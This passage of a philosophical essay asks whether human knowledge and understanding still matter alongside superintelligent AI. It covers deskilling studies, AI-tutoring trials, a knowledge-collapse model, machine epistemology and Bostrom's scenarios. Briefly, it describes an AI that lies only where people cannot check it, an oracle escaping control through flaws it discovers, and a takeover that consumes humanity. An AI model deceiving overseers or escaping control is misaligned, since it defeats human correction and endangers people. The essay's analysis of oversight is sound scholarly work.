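The remaining objection is that such losses are nothing new. Most physicists use instruments built on results they couldn't derive themselves, and most researchers leave to statistical software the calculations that people once did by hand. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in those cases the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists, whereas an AI can take over a task and leave no human who understands it. AI can also judge the results, which earlier tools left to people.

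They concede that if people could verify that an AI shared their aims, the need to catch errors would be a weaker reason for human understanding, though they think the other two reasons would weigh the same. This is a large concession because, in their framework, self-determination supports the requirement of human direction, while the requirement of understanding rests on the need to catch errors and the final value of understanding. If alignment were verified, the case for understanding would depend largely on that final value, which is the hardest part to prove to a sceptic. It would also depend on how much understanding people need in order to direct anything.

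People couldn't safely let their understanding lapse in the meantime, though, because somebody has to do the verifying and would presumably have to repeat it for each new system.

### How much understanding, and how many people?

Heidari and Mohseni write that control without understanding is not self-determination. Taken literally, this would mean that hardly any society has ever governed itself, since voters have always made decisions about currencies, epidemics and weapons that most of them couldn't explain. A taxi passenger can choose where to go without knowing how the engine works, but she needs to know where she wants to go and to notice if the driver is taking her somewhere else.

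Self-government seems to require people to understand the consequences and trade-offs of their decisions, but much less of the science behind them. Residents of a town can vote on a flood barrier designed by an AI without understanding fluid dynamics, but they need to know which homes it would protect, what it would cost, what it would do to the estuary and how reliable these predictions are. A superintelligence could probably explain all this better than any engineer.

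But whoever describes the options has a lot of power over the choice. If the AI never mentions that the town could move forty houses uphill for a tenth of the price, the vote may be free and still go the way the AI arranged. Somebody has to know enough about floods to notice the missing option. That person needn't be a typical voter, but must be able to explain the omission to voters and have a chance of being believed.

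One such person is too few. Suppose each expert has a 10% chance of noticing the omission. If twenty experts work independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will notice it, and with fifty the chance is 99.5%. But if all fifty learned about floods from the same AI and have the same gaps, the chance could be as low as 10%. A fairly small number of people may be enough for each subject, if they didn't all learn it from the system they are supposed to check and some of them have a reason to look for mistakes, as opposition parties and rival laboratories do.

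Heidari and Mohseni take a related warning from the philosopher Kenneth Boyd. A group can understand something that no single member fully grasps, but if no member needs to grasp anything, the group's understanding is empty. This could happen unintentionally if every flood engineer assumed that another had looked at the AI's calculations.

### Can a weaker mind check a stronger one?

All this assumes that experts can find a superintelligence's mistakes. Often they can, because checking an answer may be far easier than producing it. Doctors can use a clinical trial to learn that a drug cures people without knowing why it works, and a small program can check a proof that no mathematician has read.

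Such tests work less well when the results take decades to appear or when a failure would be irreversible. They hardly work at all for questions such as whether a new tax is fair. In these cases, people have to assess the AI's reasoning, which a much weaker reasoner may do badly. The doctor who is right 80% of the time gains nothing by overruling the AI that is right 99% of the time. If the AI is trying to mislead her, it can choose arguments whose flaws she is unlikely to see.

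Random checks can help people catch an AI's false answers. Suppose they pick 300 of its answers at random and investigate each one thoroughly. If 1% of all its answers are false, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one answer in 10,000 is false, the chance is 3%, which offers little protection if the false answer concerns a weapon. An AI that could tell which questions people can investigate could also answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

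People can use proof checkers, instruments and other AIs to check an AI system, provided that those AIs don't share its blind spots. Heidari and Mohseni ask only that the check not depend entirely on the system being checked.

The need to catch errors therefore gives people a stronger reason to understand some things than others. Understanding is most useful when no quick test is available and a well-trained person can follow an AI's reasoning with effort. People can manage without it when they can simply test the result, and it may not help when the reasoning is completely beyond them. Nobody knows how often people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, but they would certainly do so less often if they stopped training. *The Industrialization of Research* points out that when an AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution has every incentive to buy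 more computing and admit fewer students. Each institution may benefit from this, even if all of them later need experts who were never trained.

### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors then used it for only some examinations. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system was introduced (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations).

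The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, so if the AI caused the fall, even well-established skills can weaken within months. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed somewhat. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this, but other differences may have remained. Zhou notes that they didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could also affect the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the finding as an early signal, since seasonal variation or a trend over time could also explain it.

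A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
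|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. But some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a moderate loss or gain.

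The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors examined some patients without AI while still using it for others, and may have got used to waiting for it to mark the screen. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had to rely on themselves again. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, of more than 4,700 examinations over three years. It found no decline in doctors' performance without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. That study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the AI.

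A hospital might also accept some loss of skill. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If the AI is always on, patients may be better off even if their doctor has become worse at working alone. The lost skill matters when the system fails, or when somebody has to judge whether it still works properly.

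These doctors all kept doing colonoscopies and searching for adenomas, and most or all of them had learned to do so without AI. The studies therefore don't show what would happen to an ability that people stopped using for twenty years, or to a generation that never acquired it.

### Do students still learn?

Evidence about people who are still learning comes mostly from schools and universities. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes an experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised without AI, some with ordinary access to GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints but not answers.

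According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with ordinary access to ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a test that everyone took unaided. Bastani and colleagues conclude in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* that these students had used it as a crutch. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did only about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI, so their extra success in practice led to no additional learning that the test could detect.

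Bastani also worked on a much larger and more encouraging trial. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes. They helped lecturers design AI tools for their own classes, including practice tutors, coaches that asked questions and simulated clients for students to interview. They randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, and measured learning with exams that students took without AI.

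The AI raised exam scores by 0.26 standard deviations when Li and colleagues compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. An improvement of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked best. Most of the lecturers made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could see an answer.

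Other 2026 trials found smaller benefits. *One Click Away* reports on 18 Tennessee middle schools where students used Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor set up to coach them rather than give answers. Their mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student up about three percentiles. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested AI help combined with a rule that students keep practising until they get three answers right in a row. The rule alone didn't improve scores on a later test. Adding AI may have helped a little, mainly on the material students had practised.

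So machines don't have to make people worse at thinking, and good teachers can evidently use them to make students better at it. The result seems to depend on whether students still do the reasoning themselves. But in each of these trials, a school decided what students should learn and then tested them on it. Adults who can ask a superintelligence anything will mostly have no teacher to hold back the answer and no exam to prepare for.

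### The knowledge-collapse model

If adults learn less because AI answers their questions, the loss may not be theirs alone. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to show how a series of sensible private decisions could destroy knowledge that everybody needs. (Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, for other work.)

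The model separates general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision requires both. When people make an effort to learn, they learn about their own case and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT, gives the example of a programmer who tracks down a rare bug. She mainly wants to fix her own system, but if she posts the solution on a public forum, it will help others for years.

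In the model, AI gives advice about particular cases. The better the advice, the less people gain by studying their own cases, so they put in less effort. This makes each of them better off. But they also add less to general knowledge, and nobody takes that loss into account because each person's contribution is tiny.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X measures how accurate the shared knowledge is now, A is what people's efforts add to it and D is how fast the world changes, then the next period's stock is

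1 ÷ (1/(X + A) + D)

Suppose D is 0.1 and people's efforts add 5 units in each period. The stock then stays at 5. If AI leads people to cut their efforts and add only 1 unit, the stock falls to 3.75 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.7. In the model, the chance that people's general knowledge is accurate enough for a decision then falls from 97% to 90%.

As general knowledge declines, people have even less reason to make an effort to learn, because knowing about your own case is less useful when you know less about the subject. Whether the decline reinforces itself depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which economists call its elasticity. If the elasticity is 4, a 1% fall in the reward for extra effort reduces effort by about 4%.

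In the model, the critical value of the elasticity is 4. When little general knowledge (X) is left, the effort needed to maintain it is roughly proportional to X², while the effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X halves, a quarter of the previous effort is enough to maintain what is left. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their previous effort, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, so knowledge keeps falling until none remains.

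With an elasticity below 4, better AI therefore lowers the stock of general knowledge without creating a trap. Above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it, but one that falls below a tipping point loses all of it. If the AI's advice passes a critical level of accuracy, even a society that starts with a great deal of general knowledge ends up with none.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people are best off in the long run with moderately accurate AI. Where knowledge has already fallen too far, they propose banning the AI until knowledge recovers, then permanently capping its accuracy. Sharing knowledge more widely also helps in the model, but the benefit grows slowly. In a very large community, doubling the AI accuracy at which general knowledge can survive would require roughly squaring the number of people who pool what they learn.

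### Would people really stop learning?

Nobody has measured the elasticity that all this depends on. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider this the model's most important gap, and they expect the elasticity to differ a lot between fields. Doctors and engineers keep studying because they need a licence, worry about being sued and care about their reputation. An elasticity above 4 would be remarkably high for them, because it would mean that halving the reward for extra effort cut their effort by at least fifteen-sixteenths.

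There is some evidence that shared learning has declined. Kallel and El Louadi cite research on Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer one another's questions. It found that in the six months after ChatGPT came out, questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. The model would predict this, but programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats, and some may have used the time they saved to learn something harder.

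The model also leaves out most of the reasons people learn. In *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, neosimbionte's list of these includes curiosity, vanity, boredom, play and rebellion. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has no enthusiasts, because everyone has the same preferences, and no grandmothers to teach the young, because generations don't overlap.

A few enthusiasts can maintain a disproportionate share of general knowledge. In the earlier example, people's efforts add 5 units and the stock stays at 5. If 49 people in 50 stop learning altogether, while one in 50 keeps up her old effort whatever the AI does, efforts add only 0.1 units, but the stock settles at about 0.95. Two per cent of the effort maintains nearly a fifth of the knowledge, because what the first few people find out is worth more than what the next few add. General knowledge would be much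 poorer, but it couldn't vanish as long as the enthusiasts kept going and shared what they learned.

A more basic objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension to their model, where AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge in each period. The stock of knowledge then never reaches zero, although better AI advice still lowers it. Kallel and El Louadi reply that AI's contribution could also grow as AI improves, and cite AlphaFold's predicted protein structures as an example of what it can already add. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen their case considerably.

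If the AI is superintelligent, this objection seems to refute the prediction that good decisions would become impossible. The model assumes that advice about your own case is useless to you without general knowledge. But a patient who knows no medicine can recover by taking the tablet an AI recommends, provided the AI knows enough. Society's knowledge could grow enormously while the part that any human understood shrank. The model would then describe the danger that worries Heidari and Mohseni, in which people get excellent advice and gradually lose the ability to question it.

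The proposed cap on accuracy would be a poor way to prevent that. Kallel and El Louadi point out that no company wants to make its product worse and that countries would struggle to enforce a common limit. A cap on medical AI would also mean knowingly giving some patients the wrong treatment. Kallel and El Louadi would rather strengthen the ways people pool and check what they know.

Curiosity will preserve knowledge of some subjects better than others. Amateurs will probably go on studying astronomy and prime numbers, but few people learn about water treatment or banking regulation for fun, and a government might badly need someone who can tell when an AI is wrong about them. Compulsory training, which the Stone Center mentions as one thing that makes learning less sensitive to AI, could preserve this knowledge. But someone would have to keep paying for the training every year, even while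 the AI's answers kept turning out to be right.

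## Does it matter whether a human or a machine does the knowing?

A government that pays for water treatment experts is insuring itself against an AI's mistakes. If it were certain that the AI would never make any, it would need another reason to want a person to understand the subject too. One possible reason is that machines don't really know anything, so without the experts nobody would know how to keep the water clean. Anneborg came close to this view in 2020, using Sosa's account of knowledge and the example of a self-driving car.

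### Anneborg's self-driving car

Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only competence, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a sound judgement of one's chances of being right. In his example, a bowhunter named Diana takes a long shot in the dark while drunk. If she hits her prey through skill, her shot was apt but badly chosen. A good thinker knows when to suspend judgement, just as a good hunter knows when not to shoot. Carter and McKenna, in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*, explain that in Sosa's recent work this assessment of risk also has to guide what the person does. Diana would not meet this standard if she judged the risk correctly but then tossed a coin to decide whether to shoot.

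Anneborg argued that a self-driving car is competent. It has learned to drive, its sensors detect a flat tyre or an empty tank, and it adapts to the road and the weather. If it gets its passenger home safely, it succeeds because of this competence. But a human driver might decide that walking would be safer, whereas the car would set off whenever a passenger told it to. Anneborg concluded that machines have animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge, and suggested that this is because they lack consciousness.

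He granted the car animal knowledge too quickly, because getting home safely isn't a belief. In *Knowing Full Well*, Sosa (2010) points out that thermostats and bridges can perform well, and a bridge that withstands a storm doesn't know anything. The car's detection of a cyclist is a better example. In *the virtue epistemologist*, an interview with Marshall, Sosa says that perceptual systems aim to represent their surroundings accurately without intending to. If the car registers a cyclist because its cameras and software work well, it has something at least very like animal knowledge.

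Some philosophers would deny that a machine can know anything. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) cites Zagzebski's view that knowledge comes from acts of intellectual virtue and that virtues belong to persons. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. But Sosa counts good eyesight and memory as competences, and these don't require an admirable character. Saying that a model predicts words also only describes how it produces an answer, not whether the answer is right because of the model's competence. If a model proved the Riemann hypothesis, it would not have done so by luck. One could still insist that a machine has no beliefs, only states that do the same job, but one would need a further argument to show why this difference matters.

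### Knowing when to stop

Anneborg's point about reflection has held up well for cars. In April, an empty driverless taxi drove onto a flooded road, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). According to the recall documents, on faster roads the cars might slow down but not stop when they detected water that they might be unable to cross. Waymo's first remedy was to restrict where and when its cars could drive in bad weather, according to the American road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026). In November, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Waymo suspended the service, then paused it again a few days later ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Like Anneborg's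 human driver, the company decided that the conditions were too bad for driving.

Language models have got further. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four possible answers and then with a fifth option to decline. The less confident a model had been in its first answer, the more likely it was to decline. Confidence predicted this about ten times as strongly as the alternative explanations they tested. They then directly strengthened one model's internal confidence signals, which made it decline less often, and weakened them, which made it decline more often. The model was therefore using its confidence to decide, as Sosa requires, rather than leaving the decision to chance as Diana did with her coin.

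The instructions told the models to decline if no answer was clearly correct, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have been as careful unprompted. Liu, Gani and colleagues' (2026) survey of similar research, *Metacognition in LLMs*, found that models are often overconfident and usually only weak to moderate at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But it also describes a study in which GPT-5 could explain how it had weighed the factors in a decision about as well as people can, while the older GPT-4o could not. Machines seem to have some reflective knowledge, although it is patchy.

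### Does reflection need consciousness?

Anneborg gives little argument that it matters whether a human or a machine does the knowing. He notes that we talk of consciously reflecting and that people don't reflect while they are asleep. But people can't do long division in their sleep either, and a calculator can do it without being conscious.

Sosa's account doesn't help Anneborg much. Carter and McKenna point out that, for Sosa, reflective knowledge doesn't require conscious awareness of one's own mental states. A person can competently take it for granted, for example, that the light is good enough to see by. Consciousness isn't sufficient either. Sosa imagines a trainee pilot, Simone, who is flying a real plane but might just as easily have been in a simulator that morning, and she couldn't have told the difference. Although she is conscious, he thinks she lacks reflective knowledge that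 she is flying. Sosa does tell Marshall that people make judgements intentionally, "even consciously", but he adds that his account extends to aims that nobody intends.

Anneborg also considers calling reflective knowledge "wisdom". Machines would then have knowledge, while people would have both. The new name doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who worried about the worth of human knowledge could now worry about the worth of human wisdom. The word also fits poorly, because a wise person knows what is worth caring about, and a bookmaker can be superb at judging his own chances of being right without knowing that.

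A sufficiently good thinker may not need to reflect. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues that someone who was perfectly reliable would be no worse off for never reflecting. If he is right, people need to reflect because they make mistakes, and a superintelligence that was always right could do without it. Carter and McKenna reply that such a thinker would miss truths about its own reliability, and perhaps some understanding. This seems right, but a machine could presumably learn those truths too.

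Sosa's account therefore doesn't reserve knowledge for people. If it matters that people know things, the reason can't be that machines are unable to know them.

### Good for the world or good for the knower?

Someone who thinks knowledge is good for its own sake may mean that it has impersonal value, making the world better wherever it occurs. Or they may mean that it has personal value, which makes it good for whoever has it, as health is. A person can believe both, but the two views have very different implications once machines know more than people do.

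W. D. Ross made a strong case for impersonal value in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He compared two universes with equal virtue and pleasure, but with people in one understanding nature and its laws far better. He thought nobody could doubt that this universe was better. Impersonal value would also explain why it seems a pity that some species died out before anyone had described them, even if nobody in particular is worse off.

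If knowledge has impersonal value, machine knowledge could either dwarf human knowledge or replace it, depending on how we count. Suppose each knower's knowledge counts separately, and a company runs eight trillion copies of a machine, each of which knows as much as a person. The world's eight billion people would then supply about a tenth of a percent of the total, though exactly as much as they did before. If instead it matters only that someone knows each truth, people would add nothing by learning what a machine already knew.

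Both conclusions assume that a machine's knowledge has this value even if the machine isn't conscious. Ross thought that a universe without minds would contain nothing good in itself. If all conscious life died out and one unconscious machine went on correctly predicting the weather on Neptune, it is hard to believe that the universe would be any better for it, or for containing an accurate book that nobody will ever read. If that is right, no amount of knowledge in unconscious machines could replace human knowledge in this respect. Someone who thinks that accurate representation is valuable in itself would have to accept that the predictions about Neptune are worth something.

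The case for personal value starts from what people want for those they love. Most parents hope, for their child's sake, that the child will come to understand something of the world. Hearing that the child next door would understand it instead wouldn't console them, just as a lonely man is no less lonely because his neighbour has plenty of friends. A hedonist can reply that parents only want their children to have the enjoyment and advantages that understanding brings, which is the same disagreement as the one about Nozick's tank. But if understanding is good for people at all, a machine's understanding can't replace their own. The machine could explain the tides to the man or introduce him to people, but it couldn't understand the tides or have friends for him.

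The personal value of human knowledge is therefore the same whether or not machines are conscious, but consciousness affects the value of the machines' own knowledge. Most philosophers think nothing can be good or bad for a thing that has no experiences. If they are right, an unconscious machine's knowledge benefits nobody until someone uses it or learns from it. A conscious machine might benefit from its own knowledge, and this would not make people worse off.

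The line between a person's knowledge and a machine's isn't always sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andy Clark and David Chalmers's theory that a mind can extend beyond the skull. On this theory, if a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, what he has written in it is part of what he believes. A machine that someone consulted as constantly might hold some of their knowledge in the same way. But probably not all of the machine's knowledge would be theirs, since most of it would be answers to questions they had never asked.

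### Is it only loyalty to our own species?

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) popularised the word "speciesism" for giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species, which he compared to racism. Häggström makes a similar complaint about "anthropochauvinistic" mathematicians. If it is good that someone understands a theorem, why should it matter whether they are human?

This is no problem for people who believe only in personal value. A woman has a reason to learn astronomy because it would be good for her, and a Martian or a conscious machine might have the same reason. She can act on hers without ranking humans above other species or machines, just as a man can eat breakfast without claiming that his hunger matters more than other people's.

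It is also not speciesist to value human knowledge above an unconscious machine's if consciousness is the reason. In discussing transhumanism, Anneborg expects that people who gradually add machine parts to themselves would still be conscious. If a biologist had her neurons replaced with chips one by one, and at the end she understood and enjoyed evolutionary theory as much as ever, it would be strange to say that her understanding had lost its worth. Heidari and Mohseni don't count present AI as a member of the scientific community because it stakes no reputation on its claims, and that reason isn't about species either.

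The charge is fair against anyone who says that a conscious machine's understanding adds less to the world than a person's just because the machine isn't human, even if the two are otherwise equal. Perhaps the best defence of partiality is Bernard Williams's "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. If a human agreed with them, Williams thought the right question to ask that person was "Which side are you on?" People can care most about humanity without believing that it is the most important thing in the universe.

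This is a reasonable defence of spending money on schools for children rather than on more knowledge for machines, but it doesn't show that human knowledge is better. A father may put his daughter's drawing on the wall because she drew it, without thinking it better than a Rembrandt. His loyalty to her doesn't entitle him to ignore other children, and if machines were conscious, loyalty to humanity wouldn't entitle people to ignore them.

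### What only the knower can know

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) he argued that she still learns something when she first sees red. David Lewis replied that she gains an ability to recognise and imagine red, not a new fact. On either view, she gains something that lessons in physics alone wouldn't have given her.

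An unconscious superintelligence would be in Mary's position permanently. It could predict everything people say and do when they see red, but it wouldn't know what seeing red is like. A conscious one might find out by putting itself into a similar state. So only those who can have the experience can have this kind of knowledge, and some of them may not be human. People would lack some of it too. Thomas Nagel argued in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) that we can't know how a bat's sonar feels to the bat, and we might be just as ignorant of what it is like to be a conscious machine.

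Each person also knows some things about themselves in a way that nobody else can. In "The Problem of the Essential Indexical" (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. A superintelligence watching through the cameras could have known from the start that Perry was making a mess, but only Perry could know it by thinking "I am making a mess", the thought that made him stop. People need this kind of knowledge to act, but a machine could have helped Perry gain it by telling him that the bag was his.

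People know their own minds less well than they tend to think. They usually know without evidence whether they have a headache, whereas a superintelligence would have to rely on their behaviour or a brain scan. But they are often wrong about why they do things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Kornblith cites evidence that the colours of campaign materials influence how much people trust a politician, without their realising it. A superintelligence that had observed someone for years could easily understand their motives better than they did.

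Machines may also have some inside knowledge of themselves. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning they can predict their own responses in ways an outside observer can't. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that models could have passed some tests of this kind using only the text they were given.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) interfered with a model's processing of one sentence out of nine, without changing the words, and asked it which sentence they had altered. In the most favourable set-up, the fully pretrained model was right 89.6% of the time. But early in training, when the model was still guessing, a simple external program could already find the altered sentence from the model's internal activity 98.3% of the time. The information was evidently easy to extract,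 so the model's later success doesn't necessarily mean it can inspect the rest of its own workings.

A person's life is a mixture of these cases. A superintelligence could reconstruct much of it from letters, photographs and medical records, and get more of the dates right than the person would. But if a woman decided one evening not to leave her husband and never told anyone, the only trace may be in her memory. She could tell the machine, or a good enough brain scanner might find the memory without her telling it. Either way, the machine wouldn't remember that evening as she does, because it wasn't there.

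This may protect a large share of human knowledge if we count individual truths, because every waking minute adds new ones about what someone's experience is like. Most of these are as trivial as the number of grains in a handful of sand, but some are among the most important things a person knows, such as what it was like to have a child or lose a parent. They include almost none of what schools and universities teach. The chemistry of water treatment, for example, is the same whoever knows it, so a person needs some other reason to learn it.

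## How does the answer differ across Bostrom's scenarios?

How much reason people would have to learn chemistry depends on what the machines are doing and who controls them. Bostrom's scenarios range from human extinction to a world with hardly any problems left. The example of the oracle's cure helps us compare these scenarios because it separates five things: the patients' recovery, knowing that the drug works, understanding why it works, having worked it out, and keeping the ability to work such things out.

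### If machines take over

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. He had argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence would do research with superhuman efficiency, and that the technologies it developed could help make it unstoppably powerful.

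*Superintelligence* describes an AI that people build to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis. To improve its chances, it turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of everyone who wanted to know the answer. Nobody would be left to learn the result, even if it were a great discovery.

A takeover might leave survivors. Vets treat wild mountain gorillas for injuries and infections, and the gorillas recover without knowing that drugs exist. People under a machine's control could receive cures in the same way, but unlike gorillas, they could also keep studying. The mathematician Jean Leray spent most of the Second World War in a prison camp in Austria, where he ran a university for his fellow prisoners and developed ideas in topology that mathematicians still use. Under a takeover, knowledge like that could be as good as ever for the people who had it, but it wouldn't give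 them any say in what the machine did.

Human knowledge would be most useful before a takeover, while it might still prevent one. The encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom* outlines an illustrative takeover that begins with people using an AI only as an oracle. They keep it off the internet and allow it only limited answers to carefully defined questions. It improves itself until it is superintelligent in some domains. People then lose control of it, partly because it discovers flaws they didn't know about.

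### One power or many

Even if people stay in charge of their own lives, one power might dominate the world, or many might compete. Bostrom calls a single dominant power a singleton, whether it is an AI or a world government. It would decide who got the drug and who got the explanation. A tyrannical singleton could keep people healthy but ignorant for centuries. A benevolent one could do more for human learning than anyone else, because with no rival to fear it could keep medical schools open at a loss for just as long.

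Competing powers would be at a disadvantage if they waited for human understanding. A company that refused to sell a drug until its staff understood it would lose customers to a company that didn't wait. But competition would give people more than one machine to ask, which is some protection against lies unless the machines have a common interest in telling the same ones.

Bostrom expected competition to push wages down, possibly below what a person needs to live on, because owners can copy machine workers. He compared people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. Copying affects the price of expertise especially strongly. Six years of medical school produce one doctor, but if training a machine doctor costs £1 billion and its owner runs a million copies, the training costs £1,000 a copy. People who owned part of the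 machine economy might still be rich enough to study whatever they liked. Those who owned nothing might have neither medicine nor the time to learn about it, so in this scenario the distribution of property could matter more to human knowledge than anything about knowledge itself.

In Bostrom's most extreme scenario, which he compared to a Disneyland without children, competition favours minds that aren't conscious, until nobody is left to benefit from all the technology and medical knowledge.

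### A tool, an oracle, a genie or a sovereign

*Superintelligence* also distinguishes four kinds of system. A tool is software with no goals of its own. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of broad, long-term goals.

A tool leaves people the most to do. A chemist could use one to search a billion molecules for those that fit a certain protein, but she has to know which protein matters and what to do with the results. Bostrom doubted that very powerful software would remain so manageable, because a program that searches widely for solutions may find one that nobody intended. He described an experiment in which an automated search for a circuit that oscillated instead produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The researchers had to work out what the circuit was doing.

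With an oracle, people still have to ask the questions, make the drug and give it to patients. They have to learn at least the recipe, and they can easily ask for the reasons too. A genie told to cure the disease might do so overnight. Its owners wouldn't need the recipe, but they would have to word the command carefully to avoid getting what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Bostrom suggested that a genie could first describe the outcome it expected and let its owners cancel the command. They would have to understand the description well enough to spot anything they wouldn't like.

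A sovereign might cure the disease before anyone noticed it, and might never need to tell people anything. It could just as easily be the best teacher in history, or leave some problems alone because people enjoy working on them. What it does after the cure depends on its goals. If its designers had measured success only by how many patients recovered, it would have no reason to explain how it cured them.

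Bostrom thought the differences between oracles, genies and sovereigns were less deep than they appear. A genie given a broad enough command is nearly a sovereign, and an oracle becomes something like a genie if people ask it for instructions and follow them blindly. People with an oracle will therefore keep learning only if they want to do more than follow its instructions.

### When everything goes well

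These scenarios raise the question of whether machines will do what people want. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, assumes that they will. In the book's scenario, people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, no practical task requires human effort, and people can change human nature as they please. In Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia*, he asked, "if we assume things go well, what do we want?"

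In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom distinguishes two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines have taken over nearly all paid work. Bostrom thinks people could still live well if their culture taught them to enjoy things like conversation, nature, literature and games, and he gives historical examples of cultures of leisure.

Shallow redundancy would end most medical careers, but people would still need to study medicine to understand it. It is uncertain whether they would use their free time to do so. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a 2024 interview, Bostrom recalls that John Maynard Keynes predicted nearly a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps a quarter less and have taken most of the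 gain as extra consumption, partly to outdo each other. Some of the gain went into longer education, which is mildly encouraging, though much of that education was preparation for jobs.

In deep redundancy, human effort is unnecessary even for one's own learning, health or enjoyment. For example, tiny robots could exercise your muscles while you slept. Bostrom compares the practical necessities of life to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape, and wonders whether people without those necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs". Having to find things out is one of these necessities, and for many people it has shaped most of their childhood and a good part of their working life.

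### Writing knowledge into the brain

Learning seems safe from redundancy at first, because nobody else can do it for you. But if a machine could write the knowledge directly into your brain, you wouldn't need to study either. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously enough to give his readers a five-page handout on it. He set out what the machine would have to do in an interview with the podcaster Bi (2025), in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*:

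1. read how your synapses, the connections between brain cells, are currently configured;
2. work out what they encode;
3. calculate how to change them so that they encode the new knowledge too, without damaging what is already there or changing your personality too much;
4. physically make the changes.

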